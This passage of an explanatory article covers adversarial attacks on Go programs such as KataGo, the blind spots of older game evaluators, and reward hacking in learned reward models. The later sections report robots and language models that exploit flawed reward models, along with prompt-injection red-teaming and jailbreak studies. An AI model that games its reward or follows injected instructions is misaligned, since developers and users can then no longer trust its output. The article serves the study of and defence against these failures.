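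If ring fights varied in only seven respects, with three possibilities for each, there would be 2,187 kinds. A few examples might be enough if the network learned a rule that covered all of them. But if it learns each combination more or less separately, the developers have to supply examples of nearly all of them, and an attacker can exploit any one they missed.

Adversaries are also an inefficient way to collect the examples. Training rewards an adversary for winning, so once one kind of ring works, training does little to make it try another. The continuous adversary's inner groups, for example, were nearly identical. Each round may therefore give the victim many examples of one small family of rings and few of anything else.

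There is some evidence that KataGo's training against successive attacks is cumulative. The continuous adversary's win rate fell faster after Wu added its positions to KataGo's training than the original adversary's had after December 2022. KataGo may already have learned features of rings that it could reuse, although the attack may also have been easier to block because it was narrow. Each new adversary tended to beat older victims as well as the one it was trained against, as one would expect if later victims had gained protection against known attacks but kept the earlier victims' other weaknesses.

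### Defences that nobody has tried on this problem

Tseng and colleagues see two ways to improve adversarial training. One is to reduce the compute needed for each attack, so that the victim can train against many more of them. An attack takes about 570 V100-days on average, so a hundred attacks would use more compute than KataGo's entire training up to May 2024.

Latent adversarial training searches directly for changes to the numbers inside the victim's network that cause a serious mistake, then trains the victim to play well despite them. This might take less computation, because the attacker would not have to find a sequence of moves that leads to the mistake. But such changes might not correspond to any possible Go position, so the victim could become robust to problems it would never meet.

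Their other proposal is to make the victim learn more from each attack, so that practice against one ring helps with the rest. This more directly addresses the problem Wu describes, but they have no method for doing it. Existing training methods did not produce this kind of learning, even after exposure to many variants of the attack.

Another approach replaces ordinary self-play with training against a population of opponents. In policy-space response oracles, one such method, each new strategy trains against a mixture of all the earlier ones and then joins the population. DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego, uses a different method that aims for an unexploitable strategy. Tseng and colleagues hope that programs trained with methods like these might find the ring attack on their own and learn to defend against it before an outsider discovers it.

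A population would help only if some of its members attacked rings. If they all learned Go in the same way, they might all ignore the same captures. In the nine-round experiment, the victims trained against a growing collection of adversaries, but the next adversary still beat them. A larger population that started from more varied strategies could do better, but it would require more compute.

The victim could also keep learning after its release, using an online defence that updates the program as attackers play against it. This might block an attack after a few defeats, and an attacker could no longer train for months against a fixed target. It would help less where even one defeat was unacceptable. Attackers who knew about the updates might also try to teach the program new mistakes.

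### KataGo's training since May 2024

The May 2024 network was the strongest of its size, but KataGo's developers had already begun to release a series of larger networks. According to the update log on KataGo's training site, the first came out on 2 May 2024, and the developers expected the series to be stronger than the older one even with equal thinking time. Tseng and colleagues did not test the larger networks, which most serious users would soon have preferred, because they would have had to adapt their software.

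The run later began to use networks trained elsewhere. In March 2026 a contributor called hzy, with support from the company ZhiziGo, released a strong network trained mostly on KataGo's public data with a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a network's numbers. In April the developers added an even larger network from the same source and began using it to generate self-play games. This larger network had also trained on additional data, which the developers planned to publish. The run switched to transformers in August.

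Any of these changes might have improved or worsened how KataGo judges rings, but the log contains no mention of ring positions or tests of them. In one week after the switch to transformers, the run produced about 400,000 games. If around 0.3% of games still start from rings, KataGo plays about 1,200 such games a week.

Wu told Go Magic that the problem was still unsolved from a research perspective, because nobody knew how to make a network reliably robust to such positions. The interview appeared about five months before the first transformer joined the run.

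## How handcrafted evaluators fail, and how learned ones differ

KataGo's developers have spent four years training networks to judge rings, yet a few lines of ordinary code can count a ring's liberties without error. Go programs consisted almost entirely of such code until 2006, and most of the best chess programs used a handcrafted evaluation until about 2020. These programs had blind spots too, and amateurs exploited some of them even after giving the program an enormous head start. Many of the problems with KataGo's evaluation predate neural networks.

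### What written code can guarantee

A program can count a group's liberties like this:

1. Mark one stone of the group and put it on a list.
2. Take a stone off the list and look at the points next to it. Mark each unmarked stone of the same colour and add it to the list. Mark each unmarked empty point and add one to the count.
3. Repeat step 2 until the list is empty.

In the earlier double-counting example, the routine lists each stone in the ring once, so it stops after twelve stones with the correct count of four. Without the marks, it would go round the ring forever.

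Code can also prove that some groups are safe. In 1976 David Benson published an algorithm that finds pass-alive groups, which survive even if their owner never answers an attack. To find Black's safe groups, the algorithm lists the black groups and the regions between them, which are connected areas of empty points and white stones. A region is vital to a group if every empty point in it is a liberty of that group. The algorithm then removes from its list any group with fewer than two vital regions, and any region that borders a removed group. It repeats this until nothing changes, and the remaining groups are safe.

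The algorithm works as well on rings as on other shapes. In the two-headed dragon, two black groups form a ring and meet only at two one-point eyes, both of which look false. Each eye is a liberty of both groups, so each group has two vital regions and the algorithm correctly classifies both groups as safe.

Randall et al. (2022) still used Benson's algorithm as a baseline for newer safety tests. The algorithm leaves most groups undecided, because most living groups survive only if their owner answers the opponent's threats. But an evaluator has to score every position, including the many that no known rule can settle.

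### Scoring a position by hand

Chess programmers got that number by adding up features. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proposed one of the first scoring functions in 1950. Leaving out the king, it is

score = 9(Q − Q′) + 5(R − R′) + 3(B − B′ + N − N′) + (P − P′) − 0.5(W − W′) + 0.1(M − M′)

Q, R, B, N and P are the numbers of White's queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. W is the number of White's weak pawns, and M is the number of White's legal moves. The letters with primes are the same numbers for Black. If White has an extra knight but two fewer pawns, one more weak pawn and six fewer legal moves, the score is 3 − 2 − 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, slightly in Black's favour. A programmer who thinks White is better can see which terms to question.

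The Chessprogramming wiki points out that Go, unlike chess, has no simple evaluation based mainly on counting material. *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go* (Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud, 2013) lists what older Go programs used instead. They guessed the owner of each empty point with an influence function that spread outward from each stone. They also had several thousand handmade patterns, rules for recognising eyes, and separate searches for captures and for the life and death of groups. Couëtoux and colleagues consider the lack of a fast and reasonable evaluation function the main obstacle to progress in those years.

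### The horizon effect and locked positions

Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and former world champion of correspondence chess, named the horizon effect in the 1970s. Suppose a chess program playing White has a trapped bishop and looks four moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately. If it plays normally, Black takes the bishop and the score is −3. It can instead offer two pawns, one after the other, each of which Black has to take at once. The search then stops after the second capture, with the bishop still on the board and a score of −2. The program therefore gives up both pawns, then loses the bishop anyway and ends up at −5.

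The usual remedy is to continue the search past its limit for as long as captures are available. In this example, the extended search would include the loss of the bishop and return the correct score of −5. It would still miss slower threats, such as an attack that needs a quiet preparatory move.

Locked positions are harder because searching further doesn't help. Suppose White has an extra rook, but interlocking pawns block every way into Black's half of the board. Shannon's function gives White +5, although neither side can make progress and the game is a draw. The rook only moves back and forth, so every position still scores +5 however far the program looks ahead. KataGo's search has the same difficulty with rings.

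Chess players call a position that the weaker side can hold in this way a fortress. Neural networks did not immediately solve the problem. When the Stockfish project announced version 18 of its leading chess program, it still listed much better evaluation of fortresses among the improvements. It credited changes to the search, including one that adjusts evaluations according to patterns found during the search.

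### A win with a 29-stone handicap

The best-known defeat of a handcrafted Go program was at the US Go Congress in Santa Fe in August 1998. Martin Müller, a Go programmer and six-dan amateur, gave David Fotland's The Many Faces of Go a 29-stone handicap and won by six points. *Two Representative Computer Go Games* (Müller, 2001) gives the handicap, the margin and the game record. Many Faces was among the strongest programs in the world and won the Ing Cup, the main computer tournament, a few months later.

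Müller began by scattering stones around the board to look for weaknesses, but Many Faces defended well. He then used a confusing ko fight in the lower left to save one of his groups, and by move 85 the black group there had only one eye. Many Faces made too many moves trying to rescue it. From move 207 Müller cut off a second black group in the lower right. It seemed to have two safe eye areas, but they depended on each other in a way that let him kill the group.

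Müller thought the program's main mistake was fighting a stronger opponent on even terms when it could have protected its lead with slow, safe moves. But a more cautious program might not have done better. A few weeks earlier, the professional Janice Kim had beaten Handtalk, another leading program, with a similar handicap.

On a mailing list for Go programmers, Müller later recalled that he was allowed three attempts and won on the first. He found the game very difficult and thought he was lucky, so the result doesn't show that he could beat Many Faces reliably at 29 stones. It also differs from the ring attack because Müller was a much better player than the program, whereas the adversary that beats KataGo plays like a novice.

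### Programs that played games to the end

From 2006, the best Go programs evaluated a position by playing many rollouts, the fast simulated games that AlphaGo also used, and counting the wins. Rollouts replaced the overall scoring function, but programmers still wrote many of the rules for choosing moves in them. This method handled ordinary fights much better but introduced new errors.

Capturing races were a particular problem. Couëtoux and colleagues compare two races with no shared liberties. In one, each group has eight liberties and White has to attack at once. In the other, Black leads by eight liberties to six and should play elsewhere, because Black wins even if White moves first. They report that in 2013 no program of this kind could reliably tell the two apart.

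To judge a capturing race, a person only has to compare the two sides' liberty counts. The program tries different orders of moves instead. An attacker can fill eight liberties in 40,320 orders, all with the same result, and the program spends so much of its time comparing them that it doesn't look far enough ahead to see the capture. The fast games don't correct the mistake, because a player choosing moves by simple rules often stops filling liberties partway through. Graf, Schaefers and Platzner tried to fix this in *On Semeai Detection in Monte-Carlo Go* by adding a routine that detects and analyses capturing races during the search.

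In a 2013 paper, Shih-Chieh (Aja) Huang, who later helped to develop AlphaGo, and Martin Müller tested Go programs on two related problems: sekis, in which neither side can safely attack, and pairs of safe groups. Many accounts instead connect the paper with capturing races. Only a few of the leading programs did well. With pairs of safe groups, a small bias in the fast games can cause a large error. If each group dies in 30% of the games, and the two results are independent, both survive in only 49%. A program that needs to kill one of them to win would then rate a lost game as about even.

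*Fuego-GB Prototype at the Human machine competition in Barcelona 2010* (Müller, 2010) describes a similar failure by the program Fuego in a match against professionals. Playing Black on a 9×9 board, Fuego faced two safe white groups after about ten moves. The game was already lost, but Fuego's estimated chance of winning stayed near 50% because one of the groups often died in its fast simulated games.

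More computing time brought smaller and smaller gains, as in MoGo, a leading program of the time. On the full board, a version that played 2,000 fast games per move beat one that played 1,000 in 90.5% of games, but doubling from 256,000 to 512,000 gave a win rate of only 58.5%. Couëtoux and colleagues, who report these figures, blame positions like those above for part of the decline.

### Inconsistent evaluations in chess

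A chess program's evaluations can be inconsistent, and an observer can detect this without knowing the correct evaluation. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) used this idea to test Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), which learned chess by self-play. The paper compared pairs of positions that should have the same value. For example, rotating the board makes no difference if there are no pawns and neither king can castle. A position should also keep its value after a player makes the only legal move.

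Leela's evaluations run from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. With 400 visits, rotating or reflecting the board changed the evaluation by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of 200,000 positions, but by more than 0.5 in only 0.09%. Some contradictions were serious. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move, but after that move it gave Black no chance. Increasing the search eightfold reduced the number of contradictions by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

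Fluri and colleagues also tested Stockfish 15.1, which could use either a neural network or a handcrafted evaluation. To play as well as Leela did at 400 visits, it had to search about 81,000 positions per move with the network and 4.1 million with the handcrafted evaluation. The table shows how often the evaluation changed by more than 0.25 when it should have stayed the same.

| Change to the position | Network, 81,000 positions | Handcrafted, 4.1 million | Handcrafted, 81,000 |
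|---|---|---|---|
| Play the recommended move | 5.1% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| Swap the two colours | 4.7% | 1.4% | 4.5% |
| Play the only legal move | 2.8% | 1.7% | 5.6% |
| Rotate or reflect the board | 3.6% | 1.2% | 12.4% |

At equal strength, the handcrafted version contradicted itself less often, but it also searched fifty times as many positions. With the same amount of search, it did about as well as the network on two checks and worse on the other two. Fluri and colleagues took this as slight evidence that the extra search mattered more than the type of evaluation.

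An evaluation can pass this test by being consistent and still be wrong. Shannon's function scores the locked position with the extra rook at +5, and the score stays the same after every harmless change. A network could pass the same checks while misjudging every ring.

### Learning to play Nim

In the game of Nim, players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A complete rule for perfect play fits in one line of code. When the heap sizes are written in binary, one above another, the player to move loses against perfect play only if every column has an even number of ones.

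In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained AlphaZero-style programs to play Nim and compared the networks with this rule. The five-heap game starts with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, and each larger version adds a heap with the next odd number.

| Heaps | Possible positions | Value network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | about 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | just over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | near 50%, the same as guessing |

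The networks often did well in the positions they had encountered most often. At the start of the five-heap game, the policy network gave the winning move a probability of 97.9%. But with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, it gave 97.4% to taking eight counters from the heap of nine, which loses. The only winning move is to take seven from that heap, and the program had not found it after about 4.2 million visits.

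The visit counts suggest that both networks were at fault. The search tried the winning move once in its first 64 visits and had not returned to it after 65,536. It would have returned at once if the value network had rated the resulting position as a win.

Zhou and Riis argue that networks have difficulty learning whether a count is odd or even, because changing a single counter can reverse the answer. To support this, they replaced the networks in the five-heap game with tables that had a separate entry for every position. The table for choosing moves became about twice as accurate as the policy network, but the table for values did no better than the value network. They also tried a version in which each player owns certain heaps and only has to make their own counters last. A network learned that game within ten rounds of training, but the game is so much simpler than ordinary Nim that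 this result is weak evidence about what causes the difficulty there.

The networks were small, and they read the heaps in a fixed order even though the order doesn't affect who wins. Zhou and Riis acknowledge that other designs might do better. Nim is also an extreme case, since hiding one heap makes the rest of the position useless for predicting the winner. In Go, seeing most of the board usually gives a good idea of who is ahead.

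They found a similar failure in chess. In a game against Stockfish 12, Leela Chess Zero could have forced checkmate in five moves but did not find the mate after more than a million visits. A traditional chess search would normally find it almost at once. Leela's policy network gave the correct first move a probability of 16.5%, so the search must have gone wrong after that move, either by exploring the right continuation too little or by misjudging the positions it reached.

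### Five points of comparison

The cause of a mistake is usually easier to trace in a handcrafted program. Müller could explain Fuego's error in Barcelona by watching safe groups die in its fast games, whereas the explanation for KataGo's errors with rings is still based mainly on its behaviour. But some mistakes by handcrafted programs are also hard to explain. In the deciding game of the 1999 Ing Cup, the program Goemate retreated at move 131, which began a loss of more than ten points. Müller found the move inexplicable and could only suppose that a bug had caused it. Goemate's programmer could have run the code step by step to find the cause. KataGo's developers can also run their network step by step, but they see only millions of unlabelled numbers.

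Both kinds of program can be wrong with either high or low confidence. KataGo often gives itself a 99% chance of winning when its ring is doomed, and a handcrafted chess program can be just as confident that an extra rook will win a locked position. Fuego's mistaken estimate was near 50%. Zhou and Riis's network rated all the moves about equal at the start of the seven-heap game, but in the five-heap game it could be almost certain of a losing move. A network seems most dangerous when it has learned a rule that usually works, because it may then be just as confident about the exceptions.

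Programs shared blind spots long before they learned from self-play. Every chess program that stops its search at a fixed depth can suffer from the horizon effect, and the Go programs of 2013 all had trouble with capturing races. In both cases, different teams had used similar methods, as the developers of KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo later did. Errors can also spread from one learned evaluation to another. According to the Stockfish project, version 19 trained on hundreds of billions of positions that a Leela network had scored. If Leela's network misjudges a type of position, Stockfish's may learn the same mistake, even though the two programs search very differently.

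Handcrafted and learned evaluators differ most clearly in how widely a repair applies. A correct handwritten liberty count works for rings of every size, including untested ones. Training KataGo on rings improved its judgement of similar rings, but new adversaries could still find others that it misjudged. Handwritten repairs can still cause damage elsewhere, as when the rule against early passing made KataGo lose sekis. Changing the weight of legal moves in Shannon's function would alter the score of almost every position. A programmer also needs to know a rule before writing it. Exact liberty counts were not enough for Many Faces, because counting liberties is only a small part of judging whether a group will live.

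Players could often find the faults of handcrafted programs by playing against them. Matches against HandTalk recorded on computer-go.info are an example. In 1995 three young players training to become professionals, each about as strong as a six-dan amateur, gave HandTalk 13 stones, and two of them lost. In 1998 Jean-loup Gailly, a five-kyu amateur about ten ranks weaker, gave it 20 stones and won. One rank is worth about one handicap stone, so Gailly did roughly 17 stones better than his rank would suggest. He played the commercial version, which may have been weaker, but he had also spent many games learning how to exploit it.

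This is close to what Kellin Pelrine did against KataGo with a nine-stone handicap, so learned programs are not the only ones that weaker players can beat repeatedly. But Gailly found HandTalk's faults without a computer search, whereas the ring attack came from a trained adversary. KataGo's ordinary play is so strong that a person rarely gets far enough to notice a weakness in an unusual position. Programs that chose moves using random games were also harder to exploit than HandTalk, because they did not always repeat the same mistake.

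Researchers can search for faults in other ways. Fluri and colleagues used an algorithm that repeatedly altered chess positions to make Leela's contradictions larger. At 1,600 visits, it found differences above 0.5 in 0.2% to 0.5% of the positions it tried, compared with 0.05% for random positions. Husna and Müller (2025) compared KataGo's moves in endgame puzzles with perfect play. Such comparisons can reveal errors that no opponent has yet exploited, but only in positions simple enough for another program to solve.

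### Why Stockfish gave up its handcrafted evaluation

Stockfish's developers could read and correct their handcrafted evaluation, but they replaced it because a neural network won more games. Fluri and colleagues report that the handcrafted evaluation needed about fifty times as many positions to reach the same strength, so a player using it would have to wait much longer for moves of the same quality.

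Stockfish added a neural network in version 12, released in 2020. Programmers had long avoided neural networks in this type of chess program because they were too slow, but Stockfish's network saves time by using the fact that a position changes little from one move to the next. Its first layer adds up a set of numbers for each feature of the position, such as a white knight on a particular square. When the knight moves, the program subtracts one set and adds another instead of recalculating the whole sum. This keeps the search very fast, and on the most powerful hardware version 18 examines more than 500 million positions per second.

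The developers kept the handcrafted evaluation alongside the network for several years, then removed it in version 16.1 in 2024. That version had two networks, a large one and a smaller, faster one. The small network underperformed in some positions, and the developers removed it in version 19.

Both 2026 releases brought further gains in the project's tests. Version 18 was up to 46 Elo points stronger than version 17, and version 19 was up to 44 points stronger than version 18. A 44-point advantage corresponds to an expected score of about 56%. Like KataGo's ratings, these figures come from games between programs, so they could easily fail to reflect a rare misjudgement.

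People still handcraft part of Stockfish's evaluation by choosing the network's inputs. Version 18 added inputs that mark which pieces are under threat, and version 19 added inputs for pairs of pawns. Training then determines how much each feature matters. KataGo's network similarly receives input from a handwritten routine for ladders.

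## What the Go results imply for learned objectives

KataGo's goal, winning under the rules of Go, is fixed and correct. The cyclic attack works because the value network, which is trained to estimate how close KataGo is to winning, gets that estimate wrong. Training on ring positions improved the estimate because every finished game still had a correct result to learn from.

In some other AI systems, the learned estimate is the training objective. Chatbot developers want helpful answers but have no rule that measures helpfulness, so they ask people to compare pairs of answers and train a network, called a reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model overrates some kind of answer, the chatbot learns to give it, and there is no final result, like a win or loss in Go, to reveal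 the mistake.

A small change to a Go program's training would create the same problem. Suppose a programmer trained a new program to reach positions that KataGo's 2022 value network rated highly, without playing the games to the end. The program could get a nearly perfect score by building large rings of stones that were about to be captured.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) writes the true value of answer y to question x as u(x, y), which nobody observes directly, and the reward model's score as r̂(x, y). Developers fit r̂ to one collection of answers, but training changes the chatbot, which may then give answers that were rare or absent in that collection. Even if r̂ closely matches u on the original answers, it may not do so on the new ones. In Go, an opponent had to lead KataGo out of its training distribution, but a chatbot's own training can move its answers outside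 the distribution used to fit the reward model.

### How selection finds errors

An evaluator that misjudges one case in a thousand does little harm if cases come up at random, but much more if something selects the cases it misjudges. In the cyclic attack, an opponent selected them, but a system that searches for the highest-scoring option can do the same without one.

Suppose a program chooses among 100 equally good options, and its evaluator scores each one with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 0.1. The errors average zero, but the program picks the option with the top score, which is about 0.25 too high on average. The average excess is 0.15 with ten options and 0.49 with a million. A tree search shrinks random errors by averaging many evaluations, but picking the highest of many scores favors options that the evaluator has overrated.

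In this example, only the program's forecast is wrong, because all its options are equally good. A blind spot does more harm. Suppose one option in 1,000 is much worse than the rest but scores about 0.5 higher because the evaluator overrates its whole class. A set of 100 options has about a 10% chance of containing at least one such option, and a set of 10,000 will almost certainly contain several. If one is present, it nearly always gets the top score, so a program that considers more options is more likely to choose a bad one.

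Developers usually limit this effect by penalising a chatbot for moving too far from its original behaviour. The best policy under such a penalty gives each output z the probability

p(z) ∝ p₀(z) · exp(r(z)/λ)

Here p₀ is the original probability, r is the reward score, and a smaller λ weakens the penalty and strengthens the optimisation. The next table adapts an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026). Three outputs have true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and original probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. The reward is 0.6 times the true quality, plus a mistaken bonus of 0.4 for the third output only.

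| Optimisation | Share of the third output | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| λ = 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| λ = 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| λ = 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Mild optimisation helps, because it mostly moves probability from the second output to the first. Stronger optimisation favours the worst output, and the average reward keeps rising while quality falls. Earlier experiments found a similar pattern in real reward models. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the gap between reward and true quality grows predictably as optimisation gets stronger.

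### The argument from Go and the replies

In the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* (2023), Adam Gleave and his colleagues concluded from the attack on KataGo that a system's performance in typical situations can improve much faster than its performance in the worst case. KataGo was far above human level but still had weaknesses that many people had expected to disappear once systems became capable enough. Gleave and his colleagues were particularly concerned about plans in which a "helper AI", such as a reward model, guides the training of another system. If the helper has weaknesses like KataGo's, the other system can earn a higher rating by exploiting them than by doing its task.

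Tseng and colleagues strengthen the argument by pointing out that Go should favour robustness. The programs are far better than people, an attacker can only play legal moves, and every game is already a contest, so there is no basic conflict between playing well and resisting attack. People can easily teach a novice to defend against the ring attack. If robustness is hard to achieve even here, they argue, it will probably be harder in open-ended tasks. That last step is debatable, because one liberty can decide a game of Go, while many practical tasks tolerate small errors.

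One reply is that the Go failures came from plain self-play and from frozen weights, which let attackers practise against a copy that never changed. Neither condition has to hold for other systems. Developers of a reward model can collect new human judgements of the chatbot's latest answers and retrain the model whenever those answers exploit a flaw. On this view, weak spots in the reward model increase the amount of human data that training needs but don't stop it from working.

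Another reply is that attacks are rare and take a lot of computation to find. Finding the ring attack took a long training run, and most users will never meet anyone who has put that much effort into beating their program. This is a good argument where the danger comes from an opponent, but it is weaker where a system trains against a learned reward, because the search is then part of ordinary training.

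### Robots that open the wrong drawer

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when training alone leads a robot to exploit a reward model. In the main experiment, a simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward model, Robometer, estimated the probability of success from eight images of each attempt. The robot initially succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the upper drawer instead in 14.1%. Luo and colleagues then trained it with different rewards and measured the outcomes from the simulator's records, which the reward models did not see.

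| Reward used in training | Change in success (percentage points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another reward model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's record of task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer, with corrected images | +14.1 | +1.9 |

The 95% intervals extend about three to five points on either side of these figures, so the last two rows are consistent with no increase in wrong-drawer failures. The problem also occurred on a physical robot. In 120 trials of each kind, the untrained robot opened the wrong drawer 8.3% of the time, the Robometer-trained robots 24.2%, and the robots trained on true task completion 10.0%.

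A developer running the usual checks would have missed this. The robot's success rate rose, and Robometer seemed accurate. It scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure involved the wrong drawer. In most of the other failures, the robot made little progress and the failure was easy to recognise, so the overall figure hid the weakness. Ratings from games between KataGo networks hide the ring problem in a similar way.

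As the formula above predicts, the wrong drawer could become more common without outscoring the right one, as long as it outscored the failed attempts it could replace. Luo and colleagues tested this rule on a second task, in which the robot had to stack one cube and ignore another. Before training, they predicted which of three arrangements would go wrong. In that arrangement, the share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69%, and it did not rise in the other two.

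They repaired the reward by re-rendering the images of each attempt before scoring them, with any object that the instruction did not name back in its starting place, so opening the upper drawer earned no reward. This is closer to a handwritten liberty count than to training on more rings, because one rule covers a whole class of mistakes. The robot also trained afresh against the repaired reward, which is a tougher test than replaying old attacks. But someone had to identify the mistake first and be able to redraw the scene without it.

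### Reward models for language

Training has produced stranger exploits in language tasks. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes a model that learned to attempt a mathematics problem, then add an unrelated problem that it could solve. The reward model scored the whole text and gave it full marks, although the model had failed the original problem. The reward did not restrict the format of an answer.

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) deliberately searched for flaws in reward models by training a language model to write meaningless text that would score highly, using only the scores as feedback. The main reward model they targeted ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. They collected eight responses from the trained model to each of 100 prompts and compared the scores with those of answers by OpenAI's GPT-5.

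| Text | Average score | Share scoring above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | +17.48 | – |
| Random gibberish | −3.42 | 0% |
| Trained gibberish, first method | +33.64 | 97.6% |
| Trained gibberish, second method | +43.78 | 100% |

The reward model gave random gibberish low scores, so unfamiliar text alone was not enough to fool it. Similarly, random movement did not beat the runner in Gleave and colleagues' robot experiments.

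These numbers are evidence that a top-ranked reward model has large errors and that its scores alone are enough to find them. They do not show that ordinary chatbot training would end in gibberish, because Zhang and colleagues switched off the penalty for moving away from the original behaviour, and a developer would notice meaningless answers at once. The wrong-drawer experiment is better evidence about normal training, because the mistake there grew alongside real improvement.

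### Retraining and more varied opponents

Retraining a reward model instead of leaving its weights frozen helps to some extent. The survey on reward hacking reports that repeatedly updating a reward model with new human feedback slows the growth of the gap between reward and quality, but each round brings a smaller gain. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that adapts during training, using the internal activations of the model it is scoring. One of its examples is a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. A fixed reward model would keep rewarding this habit, but one that adapts is harder to exploit because its scoring changes.

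Retraining on human judgements is limited by what people can judge. A person can see that a robot opened the wrong drawer or that an answer is gibberish. But if a system produces a long program or an argument that its judges cannot follow, their feedback may repeat the reward model's mistake. Go does not have this limit, because the final score was beyond dispute even after KataGo misjudged a ring of stones for 200 moves.

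Training against more varied opponents also helps but does not solve the problem. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares training methods in a two-player game by freezing each trained player and training an exploiter against it until the exploiter stops improving. Players from league training and policy-space response oracles, which both use populations of opponents, were generally harder to exploit than one trained alone. But the exploiter eventually won more than half its games against each of them. The convergence guarantees for idealised self-play therefore did not hold for these practical versions either.

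Attackers can also search for difficult situations instead of training an opponent. The thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes a method called MADRID and applies it to TiZero, a program that plays simulated football. MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells and groups situations by the cell the ball is in. It repeatedly alters a starting position and keeps the versions in which TiZero does worst compared with a reference player. It stores results separately for each cell and reference player, so it finds varied weaknesses, including one involving the offside rule. This avoids a drawback of the nine-round defence in Go, where adversaries kept refining the same kind of ring. But MADRID places the players and ball itself, unlike the ring attack, so it doesn't show that an opponent could bring about these situations in a full match.

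OpenAI has tried the closest equivalent of the nine-round defence on language models, at a much larger scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker and a varied population of defenders at the same time. The attacker mostly used prompt injection, hiding instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or a file. It earned a reward when a defender followed the hidden instructions, and the defender earned one for resisting them and finishing its original task. The run used about as much computation as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs.

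The attacker found successful attacks on all of OpenAI's earlier GPT-5 models and succeeded in more scenarios than human testers had. OpenAI used it to help train GPT-5.6, which did well on a broad set of tests, but Wallace and colleagues still write that "robustness remains far from solved". One important improvement on the nine rounds in Go is that the attacker faces many defenders. It therefore has less reason to specialise in the quirks of one, and may give each of them more varied practice. As in Go, the decisive test of a model trained this way is still an attacker trained after the model is finished.

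### Larger models

The claim that capability alone will not bring robustness is easiest to test by comparing models of different sizes. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie, Gleave and colleagues (2024) did this with models from 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. They trained the models to classify text, for example as spam or not, and then searched for short strings that would reverse the answer when added to the end of the text.

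Larger models were harder to fool on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Training on attacks helped much more reliably than increasing model size, and on several tasks it cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds.

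That protection spread further in larger models. After training on strings at the end of a text, they also resisted strings placed nine-tenths of the way through, but no model reliably resisted strings at the beginning. People would regard these placements as minor variations of one trick, just as they would the different rings that beat KataGo.

Howe and colleagues also found that when attacker and defender both doubled their computation, the attacker benefited more. This advantage shrank as models grew, so they suggest that defence could eventually win. Canale (2026) reanalysed the same data in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, using a method he had registered in advance. He estimated that the computation needed to push attack success below 10% grows as N^0.60, where N is the model's size. A model ten times larger would therefore need about four times as much defensive training, but about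 ten times as much original training. This is the best evidence here for optimism about scale, though it concerns a fixed type of attack on simple classifiers.

Other comparisons are mixed:

- *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested three sizes of a reward model from the family that Zhang and colleagues attacked. The middle one was generally the most robust, and one type of attack worked better as the models grew.
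- *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) found that larger chatbots cost more to attack but were not correspondingly harder to break.
- In image recognition, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that every tenfold increase in size lowered the rate of successful attacks by about 13 percentage points. But the attacks behind that figure were disturbances such as random noise, masks and unusual styles of picture, and nobody had optimised them against the model under test.

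The image result is compatible with the Go results. Stronger KataGo networks also play better in most unfamiliar positions, but still fail in the few that an adaptive attacker finds.

Tests on widely used chatbots lead to a similar conclusion about capability. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models. Some attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%, and capability was only weakly related to resistance. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk for FAR AI, Davies (2025) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had broken the safeguards of every system it tested. Differences in capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted.

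However, Davies said that the time needed to break some models' safeguards had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. This supports the reply that attacks can become hard enough that many attackers would give up. The added difficulty offers less protection if attackers can make unlimited attempts. At a success rate of 0.5%, an attacker who made 200 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

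### Longer reasoning

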